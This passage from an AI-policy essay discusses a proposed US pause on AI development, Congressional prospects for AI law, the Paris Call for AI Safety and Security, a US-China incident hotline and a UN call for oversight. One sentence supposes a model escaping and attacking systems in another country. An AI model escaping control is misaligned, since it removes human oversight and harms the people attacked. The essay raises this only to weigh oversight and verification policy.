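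Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the race with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead allows, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume slowly if the talks failed and China was determined to race.

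The waiting period is easier to defend than Lifland's pause because it would be useful even if China did nothing. The pause could achieve much more, but it depends on how China responds, which nobody can predict. If Lifland is right that years of work remain, the waiting period alone will not be nearly enough.

### Congress and agreements between countries

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. In September, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, so a law limiting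 the pace of development would need his consent or substantial Republican support.

Lawmakers would also have to settle the dispute over state law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

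International agreements have so far required less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and a limit on the pace of development would have little effect without them.

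The United States and China have taken one small step together, toward an incident-reporting hotline. The White House announced the effort in September around a Chinese state visit, and Amodei welcomes it in a note to his November essay. A hotline could help if a model escaped and attacked systems in the other country, since each government would know whom to call. The governments could not use it to verify a freeze, because each would hear only what the other chose to report. Verification would require a way to check what large computing clusters are doing, and neither country has agreed to let the other check its clusters.

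On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That is fast for diplomacy, but if the trend METR has measured continues, the time horizon of the best models will be about ten times longer by the deadline.
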